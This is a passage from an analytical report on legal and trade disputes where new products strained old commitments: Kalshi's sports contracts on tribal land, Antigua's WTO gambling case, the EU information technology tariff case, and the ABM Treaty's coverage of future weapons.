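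She also held that the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, the later and more specific statute, governed bets that cross the boundary of tribal land. That act's definition of a "bet or wager" excludes any transaction on an exchange registered under the Commodity Exchange Act, so Kalshi's contracts were not unlawful internet gambling, wherever the customer was. Whether they broke the Commodity Exchange Act itself was for the CFTC to decide. Judge Corley was uneasy about the result, writing that Kalshi, by certifying its own contracts, "may have found a way around prohibitions on interstate gambling".

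Six months later, Judge William Conley of the Western District of Wisconsin took a different view in *Ho-Chunk Nation v. Kalshi Inc* (2026). The Ho-Chunk compact, first signed in 1992, lets the tribe take bets on sport and expressly forbids anyone else to run casino-style games under it. The tribe's gaming ordinance, which the compact incorporates, bans privately owned gambling on its land. Kalshi argued that only a party to a compact can violate it. Conley thought this would let outsiders run gambling on tribal land and leave the tribe unable to sue them. Kalshi also argued that its exchange was in New York and its servers in Ohio. Conley replied that gambling takes place where the gambler is, the same principle a court had used to rule against a tribe's own online bingo in 2018.

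He was also unconvinced by the argument based on the 2006 act, which restricts payments for gambling that other laws already prohibit. An exemption from that restriction does not make a bet legal, and Congress had provided that the act should not affect IGRA. Even if Kalshi's contracts were swaps, he saw no evidence that Congress had meant the Commodity Exchange Act to reduce tribes' rights under IGRA. He let the tribe's claim proceed but refused an immediate injunction because the tribe had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm before the case was decided.

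The Californian case then went to the Ninth Circuit, where 27 states and the District of Columbia supported the tribes. Kalshi (2026) argued in its brief that IGRA does not apply to trades on CFTC-designated exchanges, and that the tribes' reading would amount to an implied repeal of the Commodity Exchange Act. On 16 September 2026 three judges unanimously ruled for Blue Lake and Chicken Ranch. Judge Margaret McKeown found that each contract was "an act of placing a bet or wager" (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Kalshi from offering event contracts*). Neither the Interior Department's rules nor the tribes' ordinances had expressly authorised such bets. In her view the 2006 act, whose exemption had protected Kalshi in the lower court, did not cover its contracts and so could not displace IGRA.

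The two Californian rulings differ mainly in how they treat the tribes' rules, which did not mention companies like Kalshi. Judge Corley looked for a prohibition and Judge McKeown for permission, and neither found one. Judge McKeown's approach fits IGRA better, because the statute forbids casino-style gaming on tribal land unless something authorises it, so a new product that nobody anticipated is prohibited by default. Most agreements instead allow whatever the parties did not mention.

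### A court order and a regulator that conflict

On 4 November, after the case returned to her, Judge Corley barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts on the two tribes' lands while the lawsuit continues. To comply, Kalshi would need to geofence the reservations, using customers' locations to block trades there. Les Marston, a lawyer for the tribes, had said in September that the company could easily have already paid the few million dollars this would cost.

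The next day the CFTC published its interpretation of Regulation 38.151(b), which requires exchanges to give traders impartial access (Newsroom America, *CFTC Issues Interpretation on Impartial Access Requirements for Contract Markets*, 2026). The CFTC holds that an exchange generally may not restrict eligible traders based on where in the United States they are. It gave exchanges 30 days to remove such limits or explain why they could not. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said that derivatives markets must operate uniformly across the country (Oxendine, *Indian Gaming Prediction Markets and Legal Challenges*, 2026). The interpretation does not mention state courts (Tupikova, *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*, 2026).

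An exchange under a court order can easily explain why it blocks tribal land, and the CFTC has said it will look at individual circumstances before it acts. The guidance probably does more harm to tribes that have no injunction. An exchange might have agreed to block their land to avoid a lawsuit, but its regulator now disapproves, so each tribe may have to go to court for itself.

In late November a federal judge in New Mexico blocked Kalshi's sports contracts on the lands of four tribes and rejected the argument that the Commodity Exchange Act takes precedence, according to ReadWrite's *Judge orders Kalshi to geofence four New Mexico tribes* (2026).

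On 4 December the CFTC finalised rules that explicitly place sports contracts under federal jurisdiction (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*). The rules could remove one ground of the Ninth Circuit's Nevada ruling, which had treated Rule 40.11 as binding until the CFTC amended it. They should have less effect on how courts interpret "swap", because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves and need not defer to an agency. They should have the least effect on the tribes' position under IGRA, which the CFTC has no power to amend.

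### What tribes could lose, and what they have lost so far

Tribes such as the Senecas and the Seminoles have promised their states large payments in return for protected markets. The Ho-Chunk also make annual payments to Wisconsin, and gambling is their main source of revenue. A coalition of tribes told the Ninth Circuit in the Nevada case that Kalshi's reading of the law would nullify compacts and divert money from tribal governments, according to Tribal Business News.

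No tribe has yet proved a loss in these cases. The Ho-Chunk offered no evidence that casino visits or customer spending had fallen, and they identified no customer who had switched to Kalshi. Judge Conley thought any loss while the case was pending was likely to be marginal. In California, the tribes showed only that people could open the app on tribal land and that casino staff had seen customers using it.

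This is weak evidence that the harm is small. The Ho-Chunk record covered only some months of a new product, and the tribe could not see who was trading on its land. Judge Conley recognised the tribe's lack of data and strongly encouraged Kalshi to preserve records of where its bets come from. Still, most casino revenue comes from slot machines, which sports contracts do not closely resemble. The tribes with the most to lose soon are probably those that sell sports bets by phone across a whole state, as the Seminoles do.

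The victories under IGRA give these tribes limited protection. The Ho-Chunk's trust land covers about 17 square miles in 14 counties, and a customer can step outside it and trade. An injunction for tribal land protects the tribe's authority there, but its wider market depends on whether the state can enforce its own gambling law, so the tribes need the states to win too. James Meggesto (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*, expects the Nevada ruling to strengthen both tribal and state regulators, but warns that the law is unsettled.

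At least one tribe, the Tunica-Biloxi Tribe of Louisiana, has its own prediction market, which it runs with Kalshi. Such a market could give a small tribe customers far beyond its land, but it would rely on the same federal classification that other tribes are asking the courts to reject.

### New technology or a new label

Kalshi could enter states without a licence because it called its product a swap and certified that description itself. The technology alone would not have allowed this, since sportsbooks also have phone apps and Nevada still requires them to hold a licence. Technology does explain how quickly the market grew, because an app can match thousands of strangers on a single game and works as well on a reservation as in New York.

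The financial label hid little, since the customer's decision, stake and payout are almost the same as at a sportsbook, and Kalshi used the words "sports betting" in its public advertising. This is much closer to pure relabelling than electronic bingo, whose manufacturers had to redesign their machines to fit the definition.

This case also differs from the earlier gaming disputes in New York and Florida, where the state itself had let in the competing games. Here a private company classified the bets as financial contracts, and a federal agency that is not a party to any compact first allowed this and then defended it. The states have opposed the classification in court alongside the tribes.

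This makes the usual remedy hard to use. The Senecas and the Seminoles got results by withholding payments, arguing that the state had permitted the competition. A tribe facing Kalshi may have a compact that excuses payment only if the state allows a rival, which the state has not done. If so, the tribe must keep paying in full for exclusivity that the state can no longer deliver. If the compact does let the tribe stop paying, the state loses that revenue while spending its own money to fight Kalshi.

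## Antigua's case against the United States over online betting

Reclassification reduced the value of a promise the tribes had received, but it can also enlarge a promise that a government has made. In 2003 the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda (Antigua) complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that American law shut its online betting companies out of the US market. Antigua had built up the industry to replace declining income from tourism, according to Antigua News' *Antigua and Barbuda Urges Swift Resolution as 20-Year WTO Dispute with US* (2023). The WTO's judges found that the United States had promised in 1994 to let such companies in. The United States said it had never meant to make this promise, and in 2007 it announced that it would withdraw it.

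### How a country promises market access in services

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), one of the WTO's founding treaties, each member writes a schedule listing the service sectors it agrees to open, and owes market access only in those sectors. Other members can enforce every entry, as they can with tariff schedules for goods.

For each sector, the member also lists any limits it wants to keep on four means of supply, which trade lawyers call modes. In mode 1 the service crosses the border while the supplier and customer stay at home, as when a bookmaker in Antigua takes a bet from someone in Ohio. In mode 2 the customer travels to the supplier. In mode 3 the supplier sets up a business in the customer's country, and in mode 4 it sends people there to do the work. The notation is easy to misread because "None" means the member keeps no limits and so opens the mode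 completely, while "Unbound" means it promises nothing.

Entry 10.D of the American schedule reads "Other recreational services (except sporting)", with "None" for mode 1. The schedule does not mention gambling. The panel that first heard the case held that a member with "None" for mode 1 may not ban any means of delivering the service across the border, and the United States did not separately appeal this point. If "other recreational services" included gambling, the promise therefore extended to online betting, which did not yet exist as an industry when the negotiators wrote the entry.

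### Whether "recreational" included gambling

The United States argued that "sporting" covers gambling, so the words "except sporting" excluded it from the American commitments. The panel consulted thirteen dictionary definitions and concluded that the ordinary meaning of "sporting" does not include gambling. It also relied on the equivalent French and Spanish words, although the American schedule is authentic only in English.

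The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, reached the same result through different reasoning in its report on the case, *United States* (2005). It thought the panel had used dictionaries too mechanically, since some of them do connect "sporting" with betting. After also considering the rest of the schedule, other members' schedules and the purpose of the GATS, it concluded that the entry was ambiguous. It could therefore consult the negotiating record under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention.

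The record included two documents by the secretariat that served the trade negotiations. The first, a 1991 list of services known as W/120, gave nearly every subsector a code from the United Nations' Central Product Classification (CPC), which places every good and service in exactly one category. The second, a set of guidelines from 1993, advised governments to base their schedules on W/120 and to define their terms in detail if they departed from it.

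Entry 10.D of W/120, "Sporting and other recreational services", corresponds to group 964 of the CPC.

| CPC code | Service | Covered by the American promise? |
|---|---|---|
| 9641 | Sporting services, such as organising events and running facilities | No |
| 96491 | Recreation parks and beaches | Yes |
| 96492 | Gambling and betting | Yes |
| 96499 | Other recreational services | Yes |

The American entry kept the second half of W/120's wording and excluded the first. A foreign negotiator who checked the codes would have concluded that the United States had left out class 9641 and opened all of class 9649, including gambling.

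The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which argued the American case, objected that the United States had chosen not to base its schedule on the CPC. The schedule contains no CPC codes, but the Appellate Body replied that their omission was too weak a sign of such a choice when the schedule's wording matched W/120 so closely. Several drafts of the schedule had also carried a cover note stating that its commitments corresponded to W/120 except where specifically noted. The note is missing from the final version, for unclear reasons, but the entry itself did not change.

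The United States also argued, as a fallback, that gambling belonged under "Other", a category in which it had made no commitments. This contradicted its main argument, because a service can fall into only one category.

The United States' strongest argument was about intention. USTR argued in May 2007 that federal bans on interstate gambling had existed for decades, and that in 1993 no member could reasonably have thought the United States was agreeing to something that conflicted with them. It said nobody had noticed the drafting mistake until Antigua complained ten years later. That is plausible, and the panel acknowledged that the United States had not meant to make such a promise. But a schedule is part of a treaty among all the members, so judges look for their common intention. Negotiators also knew how to exclude gambling, because Austria, Finland, Sweden and the European Communities,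 among others, appear to have done so by name. Antigua called the claim of a mistake "disingenuous", according to Intellectual Property Watch (2013).

The CPC already listed gambling under recreation in 1991, so technology had not moved it from one category to another. The entry had contained an overlap between "sporting" and "other recreational" services from the start, but this mattered little until the internet let many more foreign bookmakers reach American customers.

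### Public morals and bets on horses

The GATS forbids a member to limit the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" in a sector it has fully opened. The United States pointed out that its laws banned remote gambling without stating any number. The Appellate Body held that a ban is a quota of zero, citing the 1993 guidelines, which gave a nationality requirement as an example of a limit "equivalent to zero quota".

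The United States could still rely on Article XIV of the GATS, which allows a member to depart from its promises where necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. It argued that remote gambling encourages money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by children. The panel accepted that these concerns were serious but rejected the defence because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua about less restrictive measures. The Appellate Body reversed this decision, reasoning that talks have an uncertain outcome and so are not an alternative that a judge can compare with a ban. It found that the three federal laws in the case were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order.

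Article XIV also requires a member to apply such laws without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries. The United States claimed that its bans applied equally to everyone, American or foreign. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which on its face lets American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or electronic media across state lines if both states allow it. The United States replied that this was a civil statute and could not repeal criminal laws by implication. The panel was not persuaded. It found that the United States had not proved that it treated domestic and foreign companies alike, and the Appellate Body let that finding stand. Neither decided whether the act permits such bets.

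The United States had therefore broken its promise but had an accepted excuse for everything except, possibly, bets on horses. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that both governments claimed victory. Peter Allgeier, the acting US trade representative, took the ruling to mean that the United States could keep its restrictions on online gambling if it clarified them.

Congress could have banned domestic remote betting on horse races or let Antiguan companies take those bets too. It did neither by the deadline of 3 April 2006. That September it passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which Kalshi later relied on. The act excluded bets allowed under the horse-racing act from its definition of unlawful gambling. In 2007 a WTO panel found that the United States had not complied.

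### Withdrawing the promise

Article XXI of the GATS lets a member modify or withdraw a commitment that has been in force for at least three years. The member must first negotiate compensation with any other member that claims the change will harm it. Compensation consists of new commitments in other sectors, and a dissatisfied claimant can ask for arbitration.

USTR announced in May 2007 that it was using this procedure, although its *Q&A on Impact of U.S. Compensation Offer in GATS Article XXI Negotiations* dates the start to November 2006. USTR expected "very little, if any, basis" for claims because no one had bargained for access to American gamblers, but Antigua and six other members filed claims.

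In December 2007 Canada, Japan and the European Union settled in exchange for American commitments on warehousing, private technical testing, private research and development, and the delivery of outbound international letters. USTR said it had looked for sectors where the US market was already open, and that it wanted to comply without changing any American law. The three governments received a legal guarantee of access that their companies already had. The guarantee has some value because it prevents a future Congress from closing those markets, but the United States gave up very little. Talks with India, Macau, Costa Rica and Antigua continued, according to eWeek's *U.S. Makes Deals on Internet Gambling* (2007).

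USTR argued that completing the withdrawal would make the dispute with Antigua moot. American officials have since told the WTO that they reached agreement with every claimant except Antigua.

### What Antigua won

If the loser of a WTO case fails to comply, the winner may suspend some of its own obligations towards the loser, up to the value of the trade the winner is losing each year, but it does not receive damages. Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year, according to the arbitrators' decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007). The United States told the arbitrators that the loss was no more than $0.5 million a year and that Antigua was claiming nearly four times its gross domestic product (USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement*, 2007). The arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year.

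The estimates differed so widely because the parties made different assumptions about how the United States would have complied. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its market to all remote gambling. The United States replied that it would not have had to, because its public-morals defence had succeeded for everything but horse racing. Most of the arbitrators agreed and based the award on remote bets on horses, though one dissented on this point. Although the defence had failed in part, it removed most of the value of Antigua's victory. On the American figures for Antigua's economy, the award was worth roughly 2% of the country's annual output, but it was negligible to the United States.

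Antigua also had few ways to retaliate. A winner should normally suspend obligations in the sector where it lost trade, but a country of Antigua's size can restrict few American services without hurting itself. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend its obligations on intellectual property. Antigua could, for example, allow a local company to sell American films or software without paying the owners, as long as the value stayed under $21 million a year.

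USTR's *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007) argued that letting Antigua suspend US intellectual property rights would set a harmful precedent by authorising piracy and scare foreign investors away from Antigua. The WTO gave final authorisation in January 2013, but Antigua does not appear to have used it. The warning about investors may be part of the reason, since Antigua would lose much less by threatening to suspend these rights than by doing so.

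In USTR's *Joint Press Statement* (2015), the two governments promised to seek a final settlement "as expeditiously as possible". Ten years later, Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025) reported that Antigua thought it might take "another generation". Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026) reported that the United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026. No WTO ruling orders it to pay, however. The $21 million is a ceiling on retaliation, and any payment would have to come from a settlement that the United States has little reason to sign. The Senecas could put pressure on New York by withholding money they owed it, but Antigua owed the United States no such payments.

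Antigua did at least get a final ruling. The United States has since spent years blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and has now done so 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The body no longer has any members, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case undecided indefinitely.

### China's promise on recorded music

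In December 2009 the Appellate Body decided a similar question against China, in a case the United States had brought. When China joined the WTO in 2001, its schedule opened "sound recording distribution services" to foreign companies in joint ventures with Chinese partners, but Chinese rules barred companies with foreign investors from distributing music over the internet. China argued that this commitment covered only CDs and other physical recordings, and that online music was a different service that had barely become a business in 2001.

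The Appellate Body held that "sound recording" and "distribution" are generic terms, and that what they cover can change over time in a schedule with no end date. The International Court of Justice had applied this approach, called evolutionary interpretation, to the word "commerce" five months earlier. The Appellate Body also gave a reason specific to the WTO, whose members joined in different years. If each schedule kept the meaning its words had when the country joined, two countries with identically worded commitments could have different obligations.

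In Antigua's case, by contrast, the judges asked what negotiators would have understood at the time, and used documents from the early 1990s to find out. They could do this because the classification already included gambling. Electronic music distribution, the service at issue in the China case, was too new for the same method to give a clear answer. Under both methods, the government that made the promise owed more than it said it had agreed to. The United States, which had opposed a broad reading of its own schedule, benefited from a broad reading of China's.

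China did not withdraw its entry. It may have had less need to, because its schedule still required foreign companies to work with Chinese partners and preserved its right to examine the content of recordings. Under the broader reading, foreign companies could sell music online only within those limits. The United States had written "None" for mode 1, so its only protection was the public-morals exception.

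## Tariff-free electronics that became other products

Governments also list their promises about goods in schedules, but the goods can change later. Under the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) of 1996, governments removed their tariffs on computers and related products. Ten years later a computer monitor could also show films, a television set-top box could record them, and an office printer could copy and fax. The European Union charged duty on some of these machines, reasoning that they now belonged with video equipment or photocopiers. In 2010 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had broken its promise.

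### Two ways of listing a product

Twenty-nine participants concluded the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) in Singapore in December 1996. They agreed that once participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in the listed products, they would cut duties on those products in equal steps, reaching zero by 2000. Each participant gives the zero rate to every WTO member, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)122* (2016). This is presumably why the participants wanted the agreement to cover most of the trade before they began cutting duties.

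The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) has two lists. Attachment A identifies products by their codes in the Harmonized System (HS), the international classification that customs authorities use to sort goods into more than 5,000 groups. Code 8471 60, for example, covers "input or output units" of computers. Attachment B describes 13 products in words and covers them "wherever they are classified in the HS". Negotiators used descriptions where they thought a list of codes would not work. They also gave 42 entries for chip-making equipment in Attachment A the same coverage.

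Each government then copied the lists into its own WTO schedule. The EU put customs codes beside each description and, in a note above them, promised zero duty "wherever the product is classified".

Governments resolved an early case smoothly. Personal computers had acquired multimedia functions, and the EU had classified some of them under headings for television and other electrical equipment. Members of the World Customs Organization, which maintains the Harmonized System, generally agreed that these were still computers. In February 1998 the EU proposed moving them to the computer heading at zero duty, and the change took effect in May.

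### Three products that gained functions

The later disagreements lasted much longer. In 2008, the United States, Japan and Taiwan (Chinese Taipei in the WTO) filed complaints against the EU about three products. The panel's findings are in the WTO's *European Communities and Its Member States* (2010), which uses the EU's older name in WTO law.

| Product | How the ITA listed it | EU duty | Customs reasoning |
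|---|---|---|---|
| Flat displays | By description and by code | 14% | A screen that can also take a picture from a video source is a video monitor |
| Set-top boxes | By description | Up to 14% | A box that also records, or has no conventional modem, is a different product |
| Machines that print, scan, copy and fax | By code | 6% | A machine that copies quickly is a photocopier |

The Information Technology Agreement covers flat displays "for products falling within this agreement", which include computers. The EU exempted only monitors that worked "solely or principally" with a computer from duty. In 2008 it published notes for customs officers under which a monitor did not qualify if it could connect to a DVD recorder or a games console, or if it had a DVI socket.

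Under two EU regulations from 2005, a 15-inch monitor with only an older type of computer connector entered duty-free, while one with the same size and resolution that also had DVI and video sockets owed 14%. The United States pointed out that a group including leading computer manufacturers had developed DVI in 1998 to connect personal computers to digital displays. A DVI socket was therefore poor evidence that a screen was not meant for a computer.

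The EU had kept its duty on video monitors in 1996, and it had reason to worry that it would lose much of that protection if every screen that could also connect to a computer came in free. It argued that its commitment covered only products under the 14 customs codes listed beside the description, and that the ITA excluded televisions. It also submitted negotiating papers that referred to "current product offerings". Taiwan objected that it had never had access to these papers.

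The panel held that the codes only illustrated where the EU expected to classify displays, because otherwise "wherever the product is classified" would mean very little. Participants had also put different codes beside the same description, so a promise limited by codes would have varied from country to country. The exclusion of televisions appeared only in a separate entry for monitors with cathode ray tubes. The panel considered a display to be "for" a computer if its maker had designed it for use with one, even if it had other uses. This reading probably leaves ordinary televisions outside the ITA, but it gives customs officers little help with a television that has a computer socket.

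The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) describes set-top boxes as devices "incorporating a modem for gaining access to the Internet" and able to exchange information interactively. EU guidance put boxes under headings that carried a duty if they had a hard disk or went online through an Ethernet cable, a wireless network or ISDN, a digital telephone service. The US Trade Representative said the duties in the case were "as high as 14%".

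The panel held that a box could record programmes and still have the "essential character of a set top box", and that boxes using the newer connections could match the description. The EU had drafted its guidance on hard disks in April 2007 and enforced it before publishing it officially in May 2008, which broke a separate WTO rule on publishing customs decisions.

The ITA had no description for multifunction office machines, so the case depended on which tariff codes covered them. The agreement removed tariffs on input and output units, fax machines and several kinds of photocopier, but not on photocopiers in code 9009 12, which form the image on an intermediate surface, such as a drum, before transferring it to paper. The EU put many multifunction machines in that code and charged a 6% tariff.

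A 2005 statement by the EU's customs committee treated a machine as a photocopier if it could copy 12 or more black-and-white pages a minute. For machines that could copy and fax but not connect to a computer, the EU relied on the rule that when two codes fit equally well, customs officers choose the one that comes later in the list. The photocopier code, 9009 12, comes after the fax code, 8517 21, so the EU concluded that these machines were subject to duty.

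The panel looked at how the machines worked. A photocopier under code 9009 12 uses light, lenses and mirrors to project an image of the page onto a drum, while a digital machine scans the page into a file and prints from the file. The panel therefore found that none of the disputed machines were photocopiers under that code, however fast they copied. Some were input or output units and some were fax machines, but each had to be examined to determine which. The EU objected that a digital copier without a computer connection would then be classified under "other office machines", alongside pencil sharpeners and stapling machines. That would be odd, but the panel did not rule on whether any of the disputed machines belonged there.

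By then the 2007 edition of the Harmonized System had removed code 9009 12 and created a new one for machines that combine printing, copying and faxing. The EU applied its 6% duty to some machines under the new code, arguing that this code had simply replaced the old one. The panel answered that the EU could classify the goods as it liked, but its duty still had to match the promise the EU had made under the old codes.

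### What one classification cost

In 2010 the EU was suspending its 14% duty on colour LCD monitors of up to 22 inches if the screen had one of four aspect ratios. A 14% duty on 1,000 colour monitors with DVI sockets, each with a customs value of €150, would be €21,000.

| Monitor | Duty rate in 2010 | Duty on 1,000 monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 22 inches, 16:10 screen | 0% (suspended) | €0 |
| 22 inches, 16:9 screen | 14% | €21,000 |
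| 24 inches, 16:10 screen | 14% | €21,000 |

The importer would pay €21 more in duty on a €150 monitor if its screen were slightly wider or larger. On 1,000 laser machines that could print, scan and copy, also worth €150 each, the 6% duty would come to €9,000.

Such rules also give manufacturers a reason to make worse products. A company could avoid the duty by leaving out a socket or by slowing its copier to 12 pages a minute.

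The EU said the duty suspension helped customs officers treat monitors uniformly, because the technical criteria were so numerous and complex. The complainants objected that the EU could end the suspension at will, and it was due to expire on 31 December 2010. The panel found that the suspension removed the excess duty on the monitors it covered. But even for those monitors, the EU was still treating its trading partners less favourably than it had promised.

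### Complying with the ruling and extending the list

WTO members adopted the report in September 2010. The EU accepted it and was to reduce its tariffs on the products, according to Lexgo's *European Union to reduce high tech product tariffs*. The complainants had far more scope to retaliate than Antigua did, which probably helped persuade the EU to accept the report.

Commentators disagreed about how much the ruling had settled. Conconi and Howse (2012), in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products*, argued that the ruling made promises to free trade in high-tech goods more credible and so encouraged new technology. A manufacturer could add a function with less fear of losing the zero rate. *Some Thoughts about European Communities and Its Member States*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, criticized the ruling for raising more legal issues than it resolved. This criticism seems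 fairest for office machines, where the panel left importers with a case-by-case test.

The ruling enforced the 1996 promise but could not extend it to products that matched no code or description. ITA participants could add such products at periodic meetings "in the light of technological developments", but only by consensus. By 2010 they had neither expanded the list nor removed any of the differences in how they classified the same goods. World exports of IT products had almost tripled since 1996, to about $1.4 trillion.

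The expansion came at a WTO conference in Nairobi in December 2015, nineteen years after the original agreement and five after the ruling. More than 50 WTO members agreed to remove tariffs on another 201 products, which accounted for over $1.3 trillion in trade a year, according to the WTO's summary *Information Technology Agreement*. That was nearly as much as all world exports of IT products in 2010. Some of this trade was probably in goods that already existed in 1996 but that negotiators had left out for other reasons.

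The original ITA had grown to 82 participants, but some of them, including India, did not join the expansion, so the participants are no longer all bound by the same list. This matters less than it would in most treaties, because Indian exporters also benefit when other countries cut their duties. But participants in the expansion gave up tariffs without getting the same access to India's market.

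The 2015 text, annexed to the European Commission's (2016) proposal for the EU to join, keeps both ways of listing products. Attachment A lists codes from the 2007 edition of the Harmonized System, and Attachment B lists products "wherever they are classified". The text also repeats the clause on reviewing the list as technology develops, though a similar clause had produced no additions for nineteen years.

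### How codes and descriptions held up

Product descriptions protected better against relabelling than customs codes did, because an importing country could not escape its promise by moving a product to another code. The United States won its claim that set-top boxes fit the description, but failed to prove that they also came under any of four customs codes. The complainants won on office machines using codes alone, but only for some of the machines, and the panel had to work from codes that the 2007 edition had already reorganised.

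Descriptions also have a drawback, because their wording can be disputed. A customs officer can look up a code in minutes, but the governments in this case spent two years arguing over words such as "for" and "wherever".

Some descriptions also aged much faster than others. The entry for flat displays names several technologies and then adds "and other technologies", so it could cover screens that nobody was selling in 1996. The entry for monitors covers only cathode ray tubes with dots less than 0.4 mm apart, and manufacturers have largely abandoned those tubes. Another entry names Bernoulli Box, Syquest and Zipdrive storage cartridges, which have nearly vanished. The entry for set-top boxes falls in between. It describes what the box does but also requires a modem, and the EU used the modem requirement to exclude newer boxes.

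The panel read the EU's schedule as combining the two methods, with the description setting the limits of the promise and the codes giving customs officers a place to start. This is a sensible arrangement that drafters of AI agreements could borrow, though they would still have to choose between describing what a system does and naming its components.

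## Missile treaties and weapons they had not foreseen

Two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow provided more specifically for future technology than the electronics agreement did. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. New START, signed in 2010, limited the missiles and bombers themselves. Under both treaties, the parties were to take new weapons to a joint commission. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

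### A definition with the word "currently" in it

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, and many officials thought this kept both from launching one. A country with good missile defences might escape retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get through them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), the two governments limited defences to prevent this kind of arms race.

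The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) let each side defend two areas, with at most 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Article I banned nationwide defence. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land.

Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system by its function, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might later serve the same function, so the heads of the two delegations initialled a separate text, Agreed Statement D, which appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It covers future systems "based on other physical principles" whose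 components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. Specific limits on these systems "would be subject to discussion" in the treaty's joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, and to agreement under the article on amendments.

The parties had to review the treaty every five years. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

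### Whether the treaty allowed tests of lasers in space

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". It was meant to find a defence against ballistic missiles, and some of the weapons it studied, including lasers, would have been based in space. If Article V of the ABM Treaty covered lasers, the United States could not test these weapons in orbit.

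Every U.S. administration since 1972 had assumed that the ABM Treaty covered weapons built on new technology. On this "narrow" reading, anything that does the job described in Article II is an ABM system, whatever its parts, and Article V applies to it. Either side could develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land, but could deploy it only if both agreed.

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave a different account on television, saying that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of systems that used new physical concepts and prohibited only their deployment. This became known as the "broad" reading because it gave the parties more freedom to test.

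Republican minority staff on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later set out the textual case, and Senator Mitch McConnell put their findings into the Congressional Record (McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*). They argued that if Article II already covered lasers, Article III would already forbid deploying them, and Agreed Statement D would add nothing. They also noted that Article V bans devices that quickly reload launchers. Because a laser has nothing to reload, they concluded that the whole article was about missiles. On this reading, Agreed Statement D was the only text on future systems, and it required discussion before deployment but not before testing.

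These are serious arguments, but the broad reading also creates a redundancy. If Article II covers only interceptors, launchers and radars, the word "currently" adds nothing. Moreover, the stated purpose of Agreed Statement D is to ensure that the parties keep their promise not to deploy ABM systems except where the treaty allows, so it is unlikely to have been meant to permit testing weapons in orbit. On the narrow reading, the statement still has a function, which is to set out how the parties could relax the ban for a new technology.

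The negotiating record gave the broad reading more support. According to the minority staff, the Soviet delegation accepted "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured them that the parties would settle the question of future systems elsewhere. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser and one of the negotiators in 1972, saw the history similarly. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memorandum written the day after McFarlane's broadcast, he wrote that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but that the Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment. He considered the legal position ambiguous.

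Nitze also warned that the United States might not gain if it started reading single sentences in isolation. It was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on a country's periphery and face outward. Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space, a purpose that another agreed statement allowed without qualification, so the American accusation depended on reading that statement in light of the whole treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar was a violation.

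In his directive of 11 October 1985, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), Reagan called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrow one, though this made the work somewhat slower and more expensive. The directive described the earlier American position as an expression of hopes for the treaty that the Soviet Union had never shared.

### How the narrow reading survived

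The most effective opponent of the broad reading was Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. He studied the negotiations, the two governments' conduct since 1972 and the Senate's proceedings, and concluded that the traditional reading was correct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he relied heavily on the Senate proceedings. The Senate had consented to the treaty as Nixon's officials explained it, and Nunn did not think a later president could change that meaning alone.

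The minority staff answered that the Senate acts only as a body and had approved the treaty without attaching any interpretation. They also found no statement by Nixon's secretary of state or chief negotiator that explicitly limited the testing of future systems to fixed sites on land. But Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and the main author of the broad reading, conceded that some Nixon officials had implied the narrow one. Probably the best argument on Nunn's side is that both governments had followed the narrow reading for fifteen years.

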